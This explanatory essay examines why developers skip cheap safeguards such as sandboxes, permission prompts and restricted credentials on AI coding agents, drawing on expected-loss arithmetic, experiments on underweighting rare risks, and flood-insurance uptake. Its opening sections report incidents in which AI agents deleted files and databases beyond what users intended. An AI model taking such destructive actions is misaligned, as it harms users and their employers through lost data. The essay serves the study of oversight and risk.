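# Why people and companies skip cheap safeguards on AI agents, and what changes the choice

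## The choice between a small regular cost and a rare large loss

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it carry out a task over many steps, by running commands, changing files or using online services. The most common kind writes software. A developer describes a task in ordinary language to a coding agent such as Claude Code (from the AI company Anthropic) or Codex (from OpenAI), and the agent reads the project, edits it and runs the tests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how these agents work. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions on the computer and feeds the results back to the model, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. The agent usually acts with the user's privileges, so it can delete anything the user can.

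Usually nothing goes wrong, but occasionally an agent wipes a disk or a database. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents, 72 of which caused harm in real use. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker, and the most common harm was lost data (32 cases). Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% described a loss at least partly permanent.

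A safeguard, also called a "guardrail", is any measure that reduces the chance or size of a loss from an agent. Most safeguards cost a little every day, whether or not anything goes wrong, and many users go without them. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) informally surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 38% ran them in a sandbox, the safeguard that security engineers recommend for untrusted software.

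### What the main safeguards do and cost

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of stopping an agent from posting to the internet or editing a computer's file system. In tests for *AgentBound* (2025), running an agent's tool servers (the programs that connect it to outside services) in a sandbox added only about 150 to 400 milliseconds, far less than the model takes to answer.

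Set-up and lost function are the larger burdens. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* ranks the options for Claude Code by effort, from "minimal" for the built-in sandbox on a Mac to "high" for a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Some ordinary tools also stop working inside a sandbox. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists Docker, a widely used program for packaging software, as incompatible, and Zhong and colleagues found complaints about blocked test suites and project builds. Of the 33 current and former sandbox users in Prasakis's survey, eight had trouble with networking, eight with rebuilding their working environment from scratch, and seven with moving files in and out, but nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

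A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve one action before the agent takes it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or block each of 18 actions in a simulated day. They spent 142 seconds on average, about eight seconds per action, and blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. One decision takes little time, but Zhong and colleagues describe users who would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session, and 200 prompts at that pace take 26 minutes.

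Users can avoid permission prompts by turning on a bypass mode, which lets the agent act without asking, or automated review, in which a second AI model allows or blocks each proposed action. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

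Reviewing an agent's finished work takes more work as the agent produces more, and it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a database. In a survey of 115 software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Let the Agent Do It?*, 74% said they checked the agent's changes by hand. In *SWE-chat* (2026), "vibe-coded" changes, which developers largely leave to the agent, introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per thousand added lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. Part of that gap may come from the sort of code people choose to hand over.

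Restricted credentials are passwords or access keys that permit only some actions: an agent might be able to edit records but not to remove a whole table. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open models database tasks with hidden hazards, first with the access each database grants out of the box and then with the restricted access that vendors recommend. Restriction lowered success on ordinary tasks by at most 9 percentage points, on the databases where the models were competent enough for a cost to show up. The protection was uneven:

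- On Valkey, a fast in-memory data store, the share of trials that lost original records fell from 11% to zero. Nearly all the losses had come from commands that empty an entire database, which the restricted account could not issue.
- On PostgreSQL, a standard relational database, the share stayed at 4.9%. The agent still had the right to delete rows, and it deleted them.

Backups reduce the damage from a mistake but not the chance of one. When Kaya and colleagues scripted mistakes directly on four databases, the vendors' minimum backup set-up reversed every loss of protected rows. The test was favourable because each backup was fresh and there was no later work to lose. Where backups were stored also mattered. Of the trials with live agents and unrestricted access, 392 ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of these the only thing lost was a backup copy stored beside the original data.

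### The expected-loss test

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A safeguard pays if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents:

cost of safeguard < share of loss prevented × probability of loss × size of loss

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers could price agents' mistakes, applies the same rule to single actions. An action should be reviewed or sandboxed exactly when the loss this avoids, on average, is at least the extra cost.

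An invented example shows how the rule works. A sandbox takes two minutes of a developer's time each day, which costs $3.33 at $100 an hour. Without the sandbox, there is a 1 in 20,000 chance each day of losing $500,000, an expected loss of $25 a day. If the sandbox prevents 80% of that, it avoids $20 of expected loss a day. Over a year of 240 working days, $800 of the developer's time avoids $4,800 of expected loss. The sandbox would break even if it took 12 minutes a day, or if the daily chance of loss were 1 in 120,000.

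The developer's experience will probably suggest that skipping the sandbox is the better choice. If the daily chance of a loss is p, the chance of at least one loss in n days is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 1.2% over 240 days. Almost 99% of the people who skip the sandbox for a year therefore save $800 worth of time and see no harm.

The chance of at least one loss grows with repetition, but slowly for any one developer, reaching 11% over ten years. For a company with 100 such developers, whose risks are independent, it reaches 70% in a single year. The expected loss per developer per day is $25 in both cases, but the company can more or less count on an event that most of its developers will never experience.

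### Where the average misleads

The 1 in 20,000 is illustrative, and nobody knows the real rate. Incident catalogues record failures but not the sessions in which nothing happened. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is one developer's log of 118 agent failures. Six were destructive or risky, which gives their share of the failures but not the risk per day. The rates that Kaya and colleagues measured come from small models on tasks built to contain traps. Insurers normally estimate such risks from past claims, but Xu and colleagues note that claim histories for agents do not yet exist.

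Developers cannot tell from their own experience whether the risk is low enough to justify skipping the safeguard. If the risk were as high as 1 in 80 a day, about one user in twenty would still get through a 240-day year unharmed. A year without harm therefore gives a developer about 95% confidence that the daily risk is below 1 in 80. To be equally confident that it is below the example's break-even point of 1 in 120,000, a developer would need about 360,000 days without harm, or 1,500 working years.

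The size of the loss is just as hard to estimate, because a few rare, very large losses, called tail losses, can dominate the average. Suppose that 99 losses in 100 cost $5,000 and the other costs $49.5 million. The average is still about $500,000, so the sandbox is still worth having. But someone who had studied 50 incidents would more likely than not have seen only $5,000 losses. They would put the expected loss at 25 cents a day and turn down a sandbox that costs $3.33 a day, on what looked like decent evidence. Losses from agents could plausibly vary this much. Xu and colleagues point out that the same action can be harmless in a read-only analyst's account and catastrophic in a financial workflow.

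The average loss is also the wrong guide when a single loss could end the business. A firm with $300,000 in the bank would not survive a $500,000 loss, so it could not benefit from savings in later years. Insurers allow for this by charging for bad outcomes as well as average ones. The pricing formula of Xu and colleagues, for example, adds a charge based on the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes. In the sandbox example, the average loss per developer is $6,000 a year, but the mean over the worst 5% of years is $120,000. A small firm therefore has good reason to pay more for protection than its expected loss.

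### When skipping is right

Skipping the sandbox can also make sense by the same arithmetic. If the agent works on a throwaway prototype and could destroy at most $5,000 worth of work, the expected loss is 25 cents a day, and the sandbox costs $3.33 a day to prevent 20 cents of it. A good backup that the agent can't reach similarly reduces the value of a sandbox for more valuable work, because destroyed work can be restored in a few hours instead of being lost permanently.

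One safeguard also lowers the value of the next. With the sandbox in the example in place, the remaining expected loss is $5 a day. Two hundred permission prompts would cost about $44 in time, far more than they could save. Practitioners seem to reason roughly this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they were more likely to grant a request when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. But they may relax too much, because a sandbox doesn't prevent all harm. Anthropic warns that an agent inside one can still damage any project folder it is allowed to write to, and can leak any data it can read if it has network access.

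A safeguard that works badly may not be worth using even if it takes little time or money. The sandbox in the example has to prevent at least 13% of the expected loss to justify the two minutes it takes. Prompts may also not be worth using when they show the user a command without its effects. Zhong and colleagues describe a routine-looking set-up command that runs whatever code its script contains.

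### Three reasons for skipping a safeguard that pays

Some people skip a safeguard even though it would be worth using. Some may misjudge the risk because they go by the outcomes they have seen, which are nearly all harmless. Laboratory experiments suggest that people who learn this way give rare losses too little weight. Others may never have considered the safeguard. Of the 35 people in Prasakis's survey who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had not considered one. If these are the main reasons, people should become more likely to use a safeguard after a loss that affects them or someone they know, or if it is on from the start.

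People may also judge the risk correctly but skip the safeguard because someone else would bear the loss. Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision maker an externality. In the example, the developer saves the two minutes, while the employer or its customers lose the $500,000. A developer who expects to bear 1% of the loss faces an expected loss of 25 cents a day, so skipping the safeguard is in the developer's interest. A company's customers can likewise bear the loss when the company skips a safeguard, as they do in data breaches.

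Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the problem will grow. In their model, agents' work keeps getting cheaper, but human time limits how much of it anyone can check. Firms therefore profit from deploying unchecked work, while the risk of large failures builds up for everyone else. They present this as theory, but the incentive they describe doesn't depend on advanced AI. Making the decision maker pay for the loss would do more to change that incentive than better information about risk, which would do little.

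Finally, the safeguard may take more time than it seems to. Besides the two minutes an outsider would count, the user may spend an afternoon finding out why the build fails inside the sandbox. Once such trouble averages more than 12 minutes a day, the user in the example is right to drop the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues report that repeated requests to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox push users to switch it off. In Prasakis's survey, nine of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox said that the security benefit did not seem worth the effort. Their answer could equally reflect a lot of effort or an underestimated risk. The sample was also small and drawn largely from Prasakis's own contacts and university, and a third of it worked in security.

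The reason someone later adopts a safeguard is often better evidence of why they skipped it than the skipping itself. A developer who turns on the sandbox after a colleague loses a database had probably misjudged the risk. A developer who waits until set-up takes a single command was probably right, or nearly right, about how much effort it took before.

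## Laboratory choices in which people learn to ignore a rare loss

Misjudged risk is the easiest of these explanations to isolate in a laboratory, because the experimenter can fix the odds, make the safe choice as quick as the risky one, and have participants pay for their own losses. In such experiments, people's response to a rare loss depends heavily on how they learned about it.

### Described and experienced risks

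In most early experiments on risk, researchers told people the odds. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The average loss was the same for both options, but only 20% took the gamble (Erev, 2024, *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*).

Kahneman and Tversky explained such choices with prospect theory. According to the theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability:

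attractiveness of an option = sum of (decision weight × value of outcome)

Researchers infer the weights from people's choices, so a weight measures how much an outcome affects the decision, not how likely the person thinks it is. For small probabilities, the weight is higher than the probability. For example, someone who weights a 1 in 1,000 chance as if it were 1 in 300 treats the gamble above as an average loss of about 17 and gladly pays 5 to avoid it. If people weighed the risks of AI agents this way, they would use too many safeguards.

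Barron and Erev (2003) did not tell participants the odds. Participants chose between two unmarked buttons 400 times and saw the result after each press. One button always lost 3 points. The other lost 32 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, an average loss of 3.2 points. Participants chose the second button 60% of the time even though its average loss was slightly larger, according to the summary in Barron and Yechiam (2009), *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*.

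In another problem, one button always deducted 9 points, and the other deducted 10 points nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. The second button offered a chance to escape a sure loss, but it received only 37% of the choices. This counts against explaining the earlier result solely by people's frequent willingness to gamble to escape a sure loss. In both problems, participants favoured the button that was better most of the time.

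*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds with people who learned them by trying the options. In each problem, the 100 Israeli students chose between two options. Half the students read the odds. The other half could press a button for each option as often as they liked, without winning or losing anything, before they made one choice for money. When the options were a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, 64% of those who had read the odds took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had tried the buttons. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average.

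### Why a small sample hides the loss

The usual explanation is that people rely on a small number of past outcomes. Someone who recalls five presses of the button with the 10% risk has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of recalling no loss. The gamble then seems to lose nothing, while the other button loses 3. If one of the five presses was a loss, the gamble seems to lose an average of 6.4 a press, and the person avoids it.

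The sample size of five is an illustration, so its close match with the observed 60% means little. Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) found in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors* that average sample sizes of 13 to 24 outcomes best fitted their data. Larger samples can mislead too. One loss in 11 presses averages 2.9 a press, which is still less than the safe option's 3, and 70% of samples of 11 contain one loss or none. With 20 presses, the share of samples that favour the gamble falls to 39%.

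For a loss as rare as the one in the sandbox example, the exact number hardly matters, because most developers will never see one.

Fox and Hadar (2006) objected that Hertwig and colleagues might have found only sampling error. The students who tried the buttons pressed them a median of 15 times per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true rate. In the problem with the 10% risk, all 12 students who saw too few large losses took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. The students may have weighed what they saw correctly but not seen enough. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* makes the related objection that the two groups differed in what they knew as well as in how they learned it.

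Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, removed the sampling error by having students draw all 100 balls from each of two boxes, with pencil and paper to keep a tally. The students then chose one box for a single draw for money. Only 38% chose the box with the rare prize, compared with 56% of students who had read the odds. The rare outcome was a gain here, but Barron and Yechiam found the same tendency with losses. Their 24 students chose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20, which have the same average loss. The screen showed the results of both options after every choice, so everyone saw all 15 losses. The students still chose the gamble 74% of the time.

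In the second half of that experiment, Barron and Yechiam also asked the students to estimate the risk. Their average estimate was 27%, although the rate they had seen was about 16%. By their own estimate, the gamble lost an average of 5.4 per press, nearly twice the certain loss, yet they chose it 80% of the time. Because they already overestimated the risk, more accurate beliefs about the odds would hardly have made them more careful.

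Sampling error may therefore explain much of the result when people sample freely and then choose once, but it does not explain it when people choose repeatedly and see what happens, as a developer does when deciding each day whether to use a sandbox.

A loss makes people more careful, but not by much. Across Barron and Yechiam's whole experiment, students gambled 77% of the time after a harmless round and 56% of the time right after a loss. In the second half, those rates were 81% and 74%. Erev describes other experiments in which the response to a rare outcome was weakest three rounds later and strongest after 11 to 16 rounds, perhaps because people look for patterns. The timing differed between experiments, but the results give little reason to expect one bad experience to produce a lasting habit.

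### Car radios and security updates

Drivers in Israel showed a similar change outside the laboratory. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars there paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which reduced the risk of theft. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) summarises a 2006 study by Yechiam, Erev and Barron, which found that most of these buyers stopped detaching the panel after only two weeks. They paid for the protection before they had any experience with the radio and stopped using it after parking many times without a theft.

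The drivers were also learning how annoying it was to carry the panel around, which they may have underestimated when they bought it. It is hard to say they were wrong to stop without knowing the theft rate and how much the nuisance bothered them.

*The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on a choice closer to software safeguards. Participants ran a simulated system for 20 periods of ten rounds each. They could install an update that removed the risk of losing 100 points to a security failure. The update had a known cost of 10 points, and the best policy was to install it at the first opportunity.

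Participants were less likely to update if they had experience with the system before they could choose whether to update. They also updated less when the update was sometimes free. Many behaved as if they planned to wait for a free update and then forgot. Aharonov-Majar and colleagues suggest asking users to set a default update policy before they gain experience with the system, and making free updates automatic.

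### Stating the odds

Reading the odds has little lasting effect on people's choices once they also see outcomes. Erev reports an experiment in which participants read that one option always lost 1 and the other had a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. Before seeing any results, they chose the certain loss 51% of the time. After five rounds with results, they chose the gamble 65% of the time.

In a repeated game for groups of four, Plonsky and colleagues also told participants the full odds. The reckless option gained 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 otherwise, an average loss of 0.22. The responsible option scored zero as long as nobody in the group was reckless. Participants chose the reckless option 91% of the time. That figure overstates how often they chose badly, because if one player was reckless, everyone faced a 2% risk of losing 60, and the responsible option became the worse choice.

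A version with one more option, which stood for using a health app during a pandemic, gives clearer evidence. The new option usually gained 2 points but lost 19 a tenth of the time. Whatever the other players did, it was worse on average than the responsible option. Players still chose it 62% of the time, and the reckless option's share fell to 16%. People gave up the reckless option for one that was usually more rewarding.

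Plonsky and colleagues then tried the idea in a nursing home during the COVID-19 pandemic. Use of a contact-tracing app more than tripled when the app began to save employees a little time each day, and use stayed high for at least four weeks. The equivalent safeguard for AI agents would be a sandbox that makes ordinary work slightly quicker, for example because the agent no longer has to stop to ask for permission.

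### Warning people early

The timing of a warning matters as well as its content. In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) let participants choose 100 times between a button that paid a guaranteed 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Some participants read about this risk before they started, while others read about it after 50 choices and were told it had been there all along.

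In the second 50 choices, both groups had the same information. In an experiment that showed the results of both buttons after every choice, participants warned early took the risk 53% of the time and those warned late took it 80% of the time. Barron and colleagues had excluded the few participants who saw the $15 loss. Because this exclusion could have distorted the comparison, they ran another version that hid any loss until the end and excluded nobody. In that version, participants warned early took the risk 46% of the time and those warned late 71%.

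Barron and colleagues attribute 10% to 30% of the gap to habit, since people who had often pressed the risky button before the late warning tended to keep pressing it. They attribute the rest to people giving more weight to a warning that comes first. They do not show that the late group chose badly, because the risky button paid about 11.5 cents on average, more than the safe one.

Barron and colleagues also cite the stomach drug cisapride, which received a prominent safety warning in the United States in 1995. Use then fell by 17% among new patients and rose by 2% among existing ones. Existing patients had reason to think they tolerated the drug, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, though consistent with them. A warning about running an agent without a sandbox would probably work best at installation, before the user has had a month of harmless sessions.

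### Charging for reckless choices

A charge changes the outcome people see every time, so it should work even on those who ignore rare losses. Yakobi and colleagues tested this with 85 people recruited online, who chose among three options:

- The safe option paid 1.35 points on average and never caused an accident.
- The moderately risky option paid 2 points, with a 3% chance of an accident that cost 20.
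- The very risky option paid 1.5 points, with a 6% chance of the same accident.

The experimenters placed the charge only on the moderately risky option. The table gives the share of choices each option received.

| | No charge | Charge of 0.4 | Charge of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| Moderately risky option | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| Very risky option | 7% | 6% | 23% |
| Accident rate | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

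The higher charge, 0.8, backfired because it lowered the moderately risky option's usual payoff to 1.2, below the 1.5 from the very risky one. Some participants moved to the safe option, but others moved to the very risky one, and the accident rate was about the same as with no charge.

The evidence that high charges backfire is stronger than the evidence that moderate ones help. Everyone in this experiment played the version without a charge first, so practice may explain some of the fall from 1.9% to 1.4%, but the two charges came in random order. In a second experiment with 161 people, raising the charge from 0.4 to 0.8 again increased accidents, from 2.5% to 3.6% when the safe option paid little and from 1.9% to 2.3% when it paid more.

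Permission prompts put this kind of burden on users who let an agent work under supervision. A user who gets too many prompts can switch to a bypass mode, which is more dangerous but usually more pleasant to use. Making the supervised mode more burdensome could therefore cause more accidents, unless the bypass mode also becomes more burdensome.

### Small, frequent penalties

Erev's argument for small, frequent penalties follows from the same experiments. Suppose an authority can impose a fine of 5 for every violation, or a fine of 5,000 for one violation in 1,000. People who only read about the fines should fear the large one more, as in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. But about 90% of people who break the rule 100 times will never pay the large fine, so they will learn to expect no fine. With the small fine, everyone who breaks the rule pays the first time.

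Yakobi and colleagues give the seat-belt chime as a working example. It is a trivial penalty, but an unbelted driver hears it on every trip. For AI agents, a company could add a short delay or require an explanation each time someone starts an agent without a sandbox. By Erev's reasoning, this should change daily behaviour more than threatening to dismiss whoever causes a disaster.

People can also learn to avoid the penalty without becoming any safer. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a month-long study of drivers new to Tesla's Autopilot, which reminds inattentive drivers to pay attention and escalates if they don't respond. From the first week to the fourth, escalations fell by 64%, but initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%. Drivers also spent more of the time around each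 reminder looking away or with both hands off the wheel, so they had learned to respond just enough to stop the alerts. The study followed only 14 drivers, but the same problem could easily arise with AI agents, for example if a developer who must give an explanation pastes in the same phrase every time.

### How far the results extend to real stakes

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. In the study by Hertwig and colleagues, a point was worth two cents, so the large loss was 64 cents. Participants in the experiments by Yakobi and colleagues earned about $3 each. People might think harder if they were risking a job or a business, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many developers will skip a sandbox.

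Most of the mistakes also lost people little. The gamble that attracted 60% of choices in Barron and Erev's experiment lost an average of only 0.2 points more per press than the safe button. In the sandbox example, by contrast, skipping the safeguard saves $3.33 but gives up $20 of protection. Evidence for such lopsided mistakes has to come from other experiments, such as the second one by Yakobi and colleagues. With the higher charge and the better-paying safe option, the very risky option paid 0.21 on average and the safe one paid 1.35. After 25 rounds of practice, people still chose the very risky option 33% of the time.

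The results are most likely to apply to choices people make often and quickly, with immediate feedback, such as skipping a sandbox for one task or approving the two-hundredth prompt in a coding session. Even when the possible loss is enormous, the developer usually sees only the two minutes saved. The nursing-home trial suggests that small everyday savings can affect behaviour at work too.

The results apply less to decisions that people make rarely and from written information. A household that considers an insurance policy once a year, or a board that reads a report on security risks, works from a description and gets little feedback. Developers fall in between, because they learn from their own sessions but also read about other people's lost databases. Erev's experiment with stated odds suggests that their own harmless sessions will usually influence them more than what they read, but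 its participants read a probability, not a colleague's account of a loss.

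## Flood insurance that households do not buy

Buying flood insurance is a similar choice with much more at stake. American homeowners can pay a few hundred dollars a year or risk a loss that could wipe out their savings. The government subsidises the insurance, but most owners of high-risk homes still go without it.

### How the programme works

Ordinary home insurance in the United States does not cover floods. Private insurers stopped selling flood insurance after the Great Mississippi Flood of 1927, and in 1968 Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program. Private companies sell most of the policies, but the federal government sets the prices and bears the losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025). A policy covers up to $250,000 of damage to a house and $100,000 to its contents.

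Many premiums are too low for the risk they cover. In December 2022 the median premium was $689 a year and would have had to rise to $1,288 to match the risk, according to *Flood Insurance* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The law limits most increases to 18% a year. Taxpayers cover much of the shortfall. The programme has borrowed about $38.5 billion from the Treasury since 2005, Cackley told Congress in *Flood Risk Mitigation* (2026).

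GAO's *Flood Insurance* (October 2026) reports that 86% of high-risk properties had no cover from the programme in April 2026. The government maps "special flood hazard areas", where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. An estimated 43% of properties in these areas had flood insurance, compared with 2% elsewhere.

### Risks too small to consider

In the 1970s the economist Howard Kunreuther directed a project on why people do not insure against natural disasters. His team interviewed 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas, half of them insured, and another 1,000 in earthquake areas. The even split helped the team compare buyers with non-buyers, but it kept the survey from measuring how common insurance was.

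In laboratory studies for the project, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones (*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, 1977). They discuss two explanations.

One explanation is that each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss grows with its square root. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $100,000 have the same expected loss, $100, but someone who feels losses this way would pay up to $10 to insure against the first and only 10 cents to insure against the second. This fits the preference for insuring against likelier, smaller losses, but it implies that nobody would pay the full expected loss for any insurance, and people often pay more than that.

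The other explanation is that people treat a risk below some threshold as if it were zero:

perceived expected loss = 0 if the probability is below the threshold, and probability × size of loss otherwise

Someone who disregards risks with a probability below 1% would consider insuring against a 10% risk but not a 0.1% risk, even if the possible loss rose from $100,000 to $1 million. Some threshold is reasonable because nobody has time to weigh every remote danger, but this one ignores the size of the loss. If developers think this way, vivid warnings about a deleted database will not persuade those who consider the chance of it negligible.

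When McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid for insurance against unlikely losses, some bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss. An average can hide such a split. If half the people bid zero and half bid twice the expected loss, the average bid equals the expected loss, although nobody bid that amount. If people ignore risks below some threshold probability, that could explain the zero bids but not the high ones. People who do take a small risk seriously may give it too much weight, as prospect theory predicts.

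Other evidence on the preference for insuring against likely losses is mixed. Browne and colleagues (2015) found this preference among customers of a German insurer, who favoured cover for bicycle theft over cover for floods even after the researchers accounted for expected losses. Laury and colleagues (2009) found that laboratory participants preferred to insure against unlikely losses. Michael Theil studied whether the way probabilities are stated matters and also reported contrasting results.

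People can also learn to neglect rare risks from experience, without applying a threshold. In another laboratory experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether to pay for protection and saw the result each time. Half faced an unlikely large loss and half a likelier small one, with the same expected loss. Participants bought protection more often against the likelier loss. As in Erev's experiment with stated odds, most based their choices on earlier outcomes. Those who faced frequent losses kept switching between buying protection and going without, while those who faced rare losses seldom experimented. A threshold would make people ignore a rare risk from the start, whereas people who learn from outcomes may protect themselves at first and then stop.

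### Purchases after a flood

Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2013) followed flood insurance purchases across the United States for 18 years, covering 643 floods that led to a presidential disaster declaration. In flooded communities, policies per person rose by up to 9% and then steadily declined. After nine years, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The rise is small. If 43 of every 100 homes in a community had insurance, a 9% increase would raise that to 47. But many homes in a flooded community stay dry, so owners whose homes flooded may have responded more strongly.

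The rise and fall in purchases is consistent with people giving recent floods too much weight. Prices cannot explain it, because they were nearly the same before and after a flood. New information does not explain it well either. Most communities had decades of flood records, and Gallagher calculated that people who used the full 50-year record would not have changed their estimate of the risk enough to account for the change in purchases.

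People who receive federal disaster aid often have to keep flood insurance, which could account for part of the rise. But purchases also rose in unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded one. That increase was a third as large and lasted six years. It was no greater in communities with a flood history similar to the flooded community's, so viewers seem to have responded to the news without considering how far it applied to them.

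Forgetting is one possible reason for the decline. Another is that new residents may not know about the last flood, which is consistent with purchases returning to normal faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones. Software teams could similarly lose the lesson of a deleted database as people who remember it leave.

Homeowners in Florida similarly bought less and less insurance after the severe hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. This finding comes from a study by Eckles and colleagues of policies from a state-backed property insurer, as described by PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk. Eckles suggests that homeowners took each year without a loss as evidence that they had overestimated the risk.

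### Other reasons to go without

Homeowners might have better reasons for not buying flood insurance than misjudging the risk. *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (Wagner, 2021) examined several possible reasons, using data on high-risk areas in 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states from 2001 to 2017. Premiums were about two-thirds of expected payouts, but fewer than 60% of homeowners bought insurance.

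The insurance was probably a bargain for many uninsured homeowners too, because their homes do not seem to have been safer than those of the owners who bought it. Wagner tested this using price increases that began in 2013 and affected only older houses. If owners who knew their homes were safer had dropped their insurance as prices rose, the average claim among those who stayed would have gone up, but it did not change detectably. Wagner estimates that only about half of the homeowners would pay a price equal to their expected payout.

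That result applies to high-risk areas. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) also studied lower-risk areas and found strong evidence that prices there did not reflect all the available information about risk, which attracted the owners most likely to claim. Some people in those areas may be right to go without insurance.

Some homeowners may skip flood insurance because they expect federal disaster aid. Over the past decade, that aid averaged $3,500 per homeowner, while insurance claims averaged $88,700, according to GAO's *As Flood Risks Increase, Most Americans Still Don't Have Insurance for It*. For a home with a 1% yearly chance of a flood, the expected aid is therefore $35 a year and the expected insurance payment is $887. Wagner calculates that aid would have to average $54,000 to explain why so many people go without insurance. Overestimating aid could still discourage people from buying,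 and GAO lists it among the reasons they don't. However, Wagner cites a survey in which homeowners expected about as much aid as they would actually get.

**Tight budgets.** Premiums in high-risk areas are only about 1% of median household income, and Wagner points out that many people find the money for them after a flood. A 10% price increase reduces purchases by about 2.5%, so price matters but does not seem to be the main obstacle, though it may be for poorer households, which these averages hide. An Associated Press analysis in ABC News' *Millions who need flood insurance the most don't have it* (2026) found that places with high risk and little insurance tend to be poorer. Federal policies have fallen by about 500,000 in five years, and price increases are a big factor.

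A homeowner with little equity can walk away from a ruined house and leave the lender with much of the loss. Wagner doubts that this explains much, because over 75% of homeowners in the areas studied had at least 20% equity and hurricanes raised the chance of foreclosure by only 1.6 percentage points. But *Understanding the role of home equity in flood insurance demand* reports that flood insurance purchases rose and fell with home equity during the housing boom and bust. The option to walk away may therefore discourage homeowners from buying insurance even if few of them ever default.

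**Distrust of insurers.** Homeowners have some reason to doubt that a policy will pay in full. After complaints about Hurricane Sandy claims, the government let policyholders request a review, and about 85% of those who did received more money, according to the Congressional Research Service. Wagner did not test distrust, but the study measured actual payouts, so its figures already reflect typical underpayment. Distrust would explain the gap only if homeowners expected to be treated worse than past claimants.

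Wagner concludes that hassle is not the main barrier to having flood insurance. Buying a first policy may require paperwork and a visit to measure the house, but many homeowners buy one when they move in and then let it lapse the next year, even though renewing takes one payment.

Many homeowners wrongly believe that their ordinary policy covers floods, according to GAO. In surveys that Wagner cites, about 40% of people in high-risk flood zones were "not at all worried" about flooding in the next decade, and 60% to 70% of coastal homeowners underestimated their risk compared with official models and assessments of individual properties.

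Wagner considers misjudged risk an important part of the explanation, largely because the other reasons seem too small. The size of the puzzle also depends on Hurricane Katrina, which struck in 2005. Without Katrina, prices and average payouts were about equal, and if homeowners ignored it, that would explain about 45% of the gap between what they would pay and what they could expect to receive. Someone who judged flood insurance by an ordinary year would therefore miss much of its value. Even at a price equal to the average payout, though, most people should want protection from a loss they could not afford.

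### Making people buy insurance

Homeowners in special flood hazard areas must buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage. Lenders are supposed to enforce the rule, but a 2006 study cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated compliance as low as 43% in the Midwest and as high as 88% in the West. The rule also does not cover about 13 million high-risk properties outside these areas, according to the Government Accountability Office.

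Data from New York City provide better evidence that the rule works. Among mortgaged homes in the city's flood hazard areas, the share with flood insurance rose from 61% in 2012 to 73% in 2016. Only 37% of homes there without a mortgage had insurance. Outside these areas, where the rule did not apply, 37% of homes with a mortgage and 32% of homes without one were insured. Mortgage holders were therefore only slightly more likely than other homeowners to buy insurance when it was not required.

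The rise from 61% to 73% is harder to explain. Hurricane Sandy hit the city in late 2012, and from January 2016 many more lenders had to collect the flood premium along with the mortgage payment. This should make it harder for a policy to lapse unnoticed, but there are no data on how much it helps. A required sandbox could also be dropped unnoticed if a company checks for it only when a developer first sets up an agent.

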